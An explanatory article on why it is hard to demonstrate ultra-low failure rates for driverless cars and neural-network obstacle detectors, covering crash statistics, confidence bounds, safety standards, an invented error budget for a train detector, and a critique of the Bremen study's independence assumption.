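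Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, found a similar difference in their own study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes of all kinds per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports that the IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, but that the robotaxis' crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

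Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with 58 at the human rate. Three events give a loose estimate, but the 95% upper limit is about eight, so the true rate is very probably at most one-seventh of the human rate.

Deaths are too rare to support such a conclusion on their own. At the national human rate, we would expect about three in 271 million miles. Even if none had occurred, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 1.11 deaths per 100 million miles, slightly above the human rate of 1.09. A single death would raise the limit to 1.75. Clubic reports that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. The national rate is also a rough benchmark, because it includes freeways while the record covers only city streets.

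Clubic reports that the fleet added 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June. At that pace, driving 5 billion miles would take about 25 years. Showing a fatality rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers takes 27.5 billion miles without a death, which would take nearly 140 years. A growing fleet would shorten both periods.

The record is also modest when measured in hours, the unit aviation uses. If the cars averaged 25 km/h, they drove for about 17 million hours. If a kind of failure never occurred in that time, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, 170 times the rate aviation allows for a catastrophic failure condition.

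### Why learned components need more testing

A test result holds for the conditions of the test. This is true of all software, but engineers can sometimes read a conventional program and see that it treats two situations the same way. Nobody can do this reliably with a large neural network. A detector that passes 30,000 daylight images from Phoenix without an error has a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ for images of that kind, but this bound does not apply to images taken in snow.

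The trials must also be independent. A million frames from 1,000 short drives may provide little more evidence than 1,000 independent trials if the frames within each drive look alike. Treating all the frames as independent would give a limit up to 1,000 times too low. Salako and Muhammad count each decision by the safety monitor, rather than each camera frame, as one trial, and acknowledge that successive decisions are only approximately independent.

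Some trials are also hard to score. If a monitor triggers braking and no collision follows, nobody can observe what would have happened without the braking. Testers have to simulate it, including the reactions of other road users, so the false-alarm count depends on how realistic the simulation is.

Retraining a network restarts the test count, because a test supports a reliability claim only for the version of the software tested, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out. Even a small repair to a conventional program can add a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to the harm a bad repair can do. Retraining a network to fix its errors in fog may change all of its weights, and therefore its answers in sunshine.

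Some of the evidence from an old version may still count toward a claim about a new one. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the old version has driven the 69 million clean miles needed to support its claim, and the company wants to make the same claim for the new version.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | New fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | 19 million |
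| 80% | 170 million |

At 80%, the new version needs more miles than the old one did because its claim starts from a weaker belief, that it is probably no worse than its predecessor. The old version's claim started from 90% confidence that it was 100 times safer than human drivers. The same calculation applies when a company moves an unchanged car to another city. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) observes that existing practice often reuses the old evidence in full or discards it, and proposes giving it partial weight instead.

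Deliberately hard test sets can save a great deal of time, because errors that are rare in service become frequent in the test. Suppose that pedestrians at night appear in one image in 1,000 and the network misses 1% of them. These errors then occur in one image in 100,000. Testers who choose images at random need about a million to see ten such errors, but 1,000 images of pedestrians at night would be enough. They then multiply the measured error rate by the share of such images in service:

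$$0.01 \times 0.001 = 10^{-5}.$$

The answer depends directly on that share. If the car works in a city where pedestrians at night appear in five of every 1,000 images, the true figure is 5 × 10⁻⁵, five times the estimate. Salako and Muhammad note that methods for sampling rare dangerous scenarios typically need detailed data or validated models, and a wrong model gives wrong weights.

The hard set also provides no evidence about the other 99.9% of images. To claim that errors on ordinary images are rarer than one in 100,000, testers still need to test about 300,000 ordinary images without an error, unless they have good reason to believe that nearly all errors occur in the situations they chose. That belief is hard to justify because a network can fail on images that look easy to a person.

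### What standards accept

Aviation's software rules do not require a measured failure probability. Littlewood and Strigini quote the guideline DO-178, whose drafters concluded that no available method could estimate the probability of software errors with enough confidence. Certification therefore depends on how developers write, check and document the software. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini called this insufficient because good practice does not guarantee a particular failure rate. By 2011 other engineers were citing their arguments to defend the guideline, arguing that nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed and said assessors should state how confident they are, even if the answer is uncomfortable.

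IEC 61508 is the industrial standard behind the safety integrity levels (SILs). According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at SIL 4, but also recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

In August 2026, Salako and Muhammad summarised the standards for cars, which deal more directly with learned components. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. The rating determines how rigorous the development must be. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, whereas ISO 21448 covers harm from the limits of a function, including harm from a network's valid but wrong outputs. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to AI components and gives a framework for arguing that they are safe. The US standard ANSI/UL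 4600 helps assessors scrutinise the evidence behind such an argument.

Salako and Muhammad describe these standards as governing processes, evidence and arguments. They mention no failure rate that a designer may claim for a trained network, and no lower rate for several networks that check one another. To claim a lower rate because of such redundancy, a designer has to show how often the networks fail together. A large enough test can show this for modest failure-rate targets, but not for a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, by Butler and Finelli's argument.

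## What does a complete error budget look like?

An error budget lists every way a wrong output can reach the machine, with a rate for each. Engineers add up the rates and compare the total with the target. The example here is an obstacle detector for a driverless train. The system and all its numbers are invented. An obstacle appears on the track about once an hour, so there is about one demand per hour. The target is at most 10⁻⁷ undetected misses per hour, the limit for SIL 3.

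### An invented budget

Two networks, model A and model B, process the camera images, and the train brakes if either reports an obstacle. Model A misses one obstacle in 1,000, and model B misses 30% of the obstacles that A misses.

| Source of undetected misses | Invented figures | Rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Data links with a 32-bit check | 0.43 corrupted messages per hour, one in 2³² accepted | 10⁻¹⁰ |
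| Hardware corruption | 10⁻⁵ wrong results per hour, checker misses one in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ |
| Both models miss the obstacle | 1 obstacle per hour × 10⁻³ × 0.3 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Total | | 3.0001 × 10⁻⁴ |

The total is 3,000 times the target, and nearly all of it comes from valid but wrong outputs. If model B also missed one obstacle in 1,000 and the two models failed independently, they would miss the same obstacle 10⁻⁶ times per hour, which is still ten times the target.

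Replacing the 32-bit check with a 64-bit one would lower the total by less than one part in a million. A perfect hardware checker would lower it by about 0.003%. Retraining model B so that it misses 29% of the cases A misses, instead of 30%, would lower the total by about 1,000 times as much as removing both of the other terms.

### The monitor that would close the gap

Suppose the designers add a monitor that can also stop the train. The links and the hardware use up about a tenth of the target, which leaves 9 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for obstacles that both models and the monitor miss. Both models miss the same obstacle at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, so the monitor can miss at most a fraction 3 × 10⁻⁴ of those obstacles, which means it has to catch 99.97% of them. Its coverage of errors that only one model makes doesn't count, because the other model already catches those.

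To support this figure with 95% confidence, the rule of three requires 10,000 joint failures of the models with no misses by the monitor. The models fail together once in about 3,300 hours, so collecting 10,000 cases in service takes 33 million hours, or 3,800 years for one train. Testing the whole system without knowing anything about its parts takes 30 million hours.

The two figures agree because the rate of joint failures cancels out. If the models fail together *J* times per hour and the monitor may miss a fraction *m* of those failures, the test takes

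$$\frac{3}{m}\times\frac{1}{J}=\frac{3}{mJ}$$

hours, and *mJ* is the rate that the testers want to demonstrate. Better models don't shorten the test either. If they failed together 100 times less often, the monitor could miss 3% of the joint failures, and 100 cases would be enough. But each case would then take 330,000 hours to occur, so the test would still last 33 million hours.

The models' own figures are much easier to measure. Among 100,000 obstacles, model A would miss about 100, and model B would also miss about 30 of those, which is enough to place the shared fraction between roughly 20% and 40%. A fleet of 100 trains would meet 100,000 obstacles in six weeks. As with the two reactor channels, the chances that each limit is wrong add up, so 97.5% confidence in each limit gives at least 95% confidence in their product.

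### What would shorten the test

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviews ten ways of reducing the road testing of driver assistance systems and self-driving cars. It finds substantial gaps or weaknesses in all of them and concludes that none can fully replace road tests. Some of these methods would save a great deal of time in testing the invented detector if testers accepted their assumptions.

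| Method | Test needed | What the testers have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary service at 95% confidence | 30 million hours | The test conditions match later service |
| 67% confidence instead of 95% | 11 million hours | It is acceptable for a system just at the limit to pass one time in three |
| 90% prior confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁹ | 7.5 million hours | The prior confidence is justified |
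| An obstacle placed on a test track every minute | 500,000 hours | Staged obstacles fool the system as often as real ones |
| The monitor tested on 10,000 ordinary obstacles | 10,000 hours | The monitor is no more likely to fail when the models do |

Betschinske and colleagues report that ISO 21448 prescribes no confidence level and uses 67% in its example. They warn that lowering the level without a good argument could count as negligence. They also recommend a neutral prior until engineers agree on a method for including expert knowledge. The required test hours depend on which neutral prior is used. They equal 3.0 divided by the target rate under a flat prior, and 1.9 divided by the target rate under Jeffreys' prior, another common choice. Switching from the flat prior to Jeffreys' would cut the test hours by more than a third without any new evidence about the train.

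The last row of the table saves the most but has the weakest support. To check its assumption, testers would have to observe the monitor on obstacles where both models fail, and the assumption was meant to avoid that test.

Designers could instead search recordings for images that fool both models and run the monitor on those. This works if the collected images resemble the ones that will fool the models in service. Recordings also become much less useful when they change the camera or its mounting position, because the new system would have seen different images.

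Another approach is to study near misses, which are more frequent than failures. Testers could record how late the system recognised each obstacle, fit a curve to the latest detections and extrapolate to obstacles that it recognises too late or never. In the studies that Betschinske and colleagues cite, collision rates extrapolated from near misses matched traffic statistics and needed much less driving than a direct test. The results depended heavily on how the researchers measured a near miss. A network that never recognises wheelchair users might produce no near misses with them, in which case the curve would not reveal the problem.

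Testers can also save time by counting harm instead of errors. If the target applied to serious collisions and only one missed obstacle in ten caused a serious collision, the train could miss ten times as many obstacles and still meet the target, and the test would shrink to 3 million hours. The testers would need evidence for the one-in-ten figure, which may change with the train's speed and route.

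### The Bremen study

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) calculated such a budget for a proposed design, considering freight trains that run at up to 120 km/h on ordinary open track with no staff on board. They used a target of 10⁻⁷ undetected misses per hour, arguing that a freight train's collision with an obstacle endangers fewer people than a passenger train's.

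Their basic module has two channels, each with its own camera, processor board and power supply. One channel uses a neural network and the other conventional image processing. A voter reports an obstacle if either channel does, and raises an error flag if they disagree. (The study calls this two-out-of-two, because both channels must agree that the track is clear. In the example of the press, the same arrangement was one-out-of-two, because either unit could stop the machine.)

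The researchers drew a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to the combinations of causes that can produce it. The failure at the top is the module reporting a clear track when there is an obstacle. One branch covers cases where the channels disagree and a hardware fault makes the voter ignore the disagreement. The other covers cases where both channels fail at once, either because both cameras deliver bad images or because both recognition programs overlook the obstacle. The tree leaves out programming mistakes because the researchers assumed that developers would write all the software to the strictest level, SIL 4.

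They then turned the module into a Markov model, which describes a system as a set of states with a rate for each change between them. A program calculated the module's miss probability as a formula in the two channels' error rates. They took these rates from published work on image recognition, which suggested that neither kind of channel misclassified fewer than 2% of images. For the worked example they used 4%, which gave

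$$0.04 \times 0.04 = 0.0016.$$

Faults in the cameras and the voter made almost no difference. With an obstacle or a degraded image twice a day, one module would fail about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour. (The 2023 paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵, but its own factors multiply to the higher figure, which a later report gives.) The researchers therefore combined three modules and had the train brake unless all three agreed that the track was clear:

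$$\frac{2}{24} \times 0.0016^3 = 3.4 \times 10^{-10} \text{ per hour}.$$

This is almost 300 times below the target. They concluded that such a detector could already be certified using cameras alone.

### Where the independence came from

The result comes from multiplying six error rates of 4%, so it depends on the six channels failing independently. Because the channels use separate hardware, it is reasonable to assume that their hardware faults are independent. Fog, snow and sandstorms affect every camera, but the researchers expected at least one channel to detect that its images had become useless and stop the train.

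They proposed a statistical test for the recognition programs. Testers would use an existing method to identify the pixels that determined each channel's answer on the same images, then check whether the two sets of pixels were statistically independent. If they were, the researchers inferred that the channels also missed obstacles independently. Otherwise, the developers would retrain the network or change its structure.

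That inference fails if some obstacles are harder to see than others. Suppose one obstacle in ten is hard to see, such as a dark object at dusk, and each channel misses 40% of these and none of the others. Each channel then misses 4% of all obstacles, as in the study. Even if the channels use completely different pixels and fail independently on any given hard obstacle, all six miss 0.1 × 0.4⁶, or 0.04%, of obstacles. That gives 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ undetected misses per hour, 340 times the target and 100,000 times the study's result. Eckhardt and Lee described this effect for separately written programs. The study treats the three modules as independent simply because they have different training and different image recognition software.

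The researchers also noted that the European railway standard EN 50129 lets designers take credit for redundancy only against random hardware faults, not against errors from imperfect training. They proposed certifying the detector under ANSI/UL 4600 instead.

### Testing the channels

*A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) shows how to confirm the 4% figure for one network. The simple method, counting errors on labelled images, takes about 370,000 images to estimate the rate to within 0.001 with 99.9% confidence. But images that look varied to a person may all exercise the same parts of the network, so the researchers doubted that anyone could show such a sample to be representative.

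Their alternative divides the possible images into classes that the network treats alike, and continues testing until every known class has appeared. This is the coupon collector's problem of how many packets it takes to get every card in a set. In their example there are 330 classes of errors, each containing about one image in 8,000, and covering them all takes about 53,000 images on average. They used 450,000 images, in five batches of 90,000, and estimated that any class still undiscovered would contain at most one image in 100,000. The numbers were fictitious because no public collection of railway obstacles existed, and they had tested their method for finding classes only on a small network trained on handwritten digits.

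They considered an undiscovered class of that size negligible. It is negligible compared with one channel's 4% error rate, but not if the same images fool every channel. If one obstacle in 100,000 belonged to such a class, the complete detector would miss such obstacles 8 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, eight times the target.

A better test would run all six channels on the same images and count the obstacles that all of them miss. With two demands a day, the target allows one such miss in about 830,000 obstacles. By the rule of three, 2.5 million varied obstacles without a joint miss would support the target without assuming that the channels fail independently. Collecting that many would be a large but feasible task, since testers could record obstacles far faster than a train meets them. The images would still have to represent the obstacles that trains meet.

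The design could also stop trains too often. The example in the 2023 report has a false alarm rate of 2% per channel. If false alarms were independent, at least one of the six channels would report an obstacle on 11% of clear images. At ten images a second, the train would brake almost at once unless the voter required alarms on several images in a row. The report suggests that better-trained channels might allow two-out-of-three voting among the modules, which would reduce unnecessary stops.

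### Later railway work

*Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023) examined the narrower task of recognising railway signs and suggested that a similar architecture might next be used for obstacle detection. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025) addressed the target by examining how well human drivers detect obstacles. A German research project, ATO-Risk, had already estimated drivers' error rates for various cases, but several researchers prefer continuous measures, such as the distance at which the driver notices the obstacle.

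Distance matters for the Bremen budget too, because it counts each obstacle as either detected or missed. A freight train travelling at 120 km/h and braking at 0.5 m/s² needs about 1.1 kilometres to stop. If its detector recognises a car on the track at 400 metres, the budget counts the car as detected even though the train still hits it.
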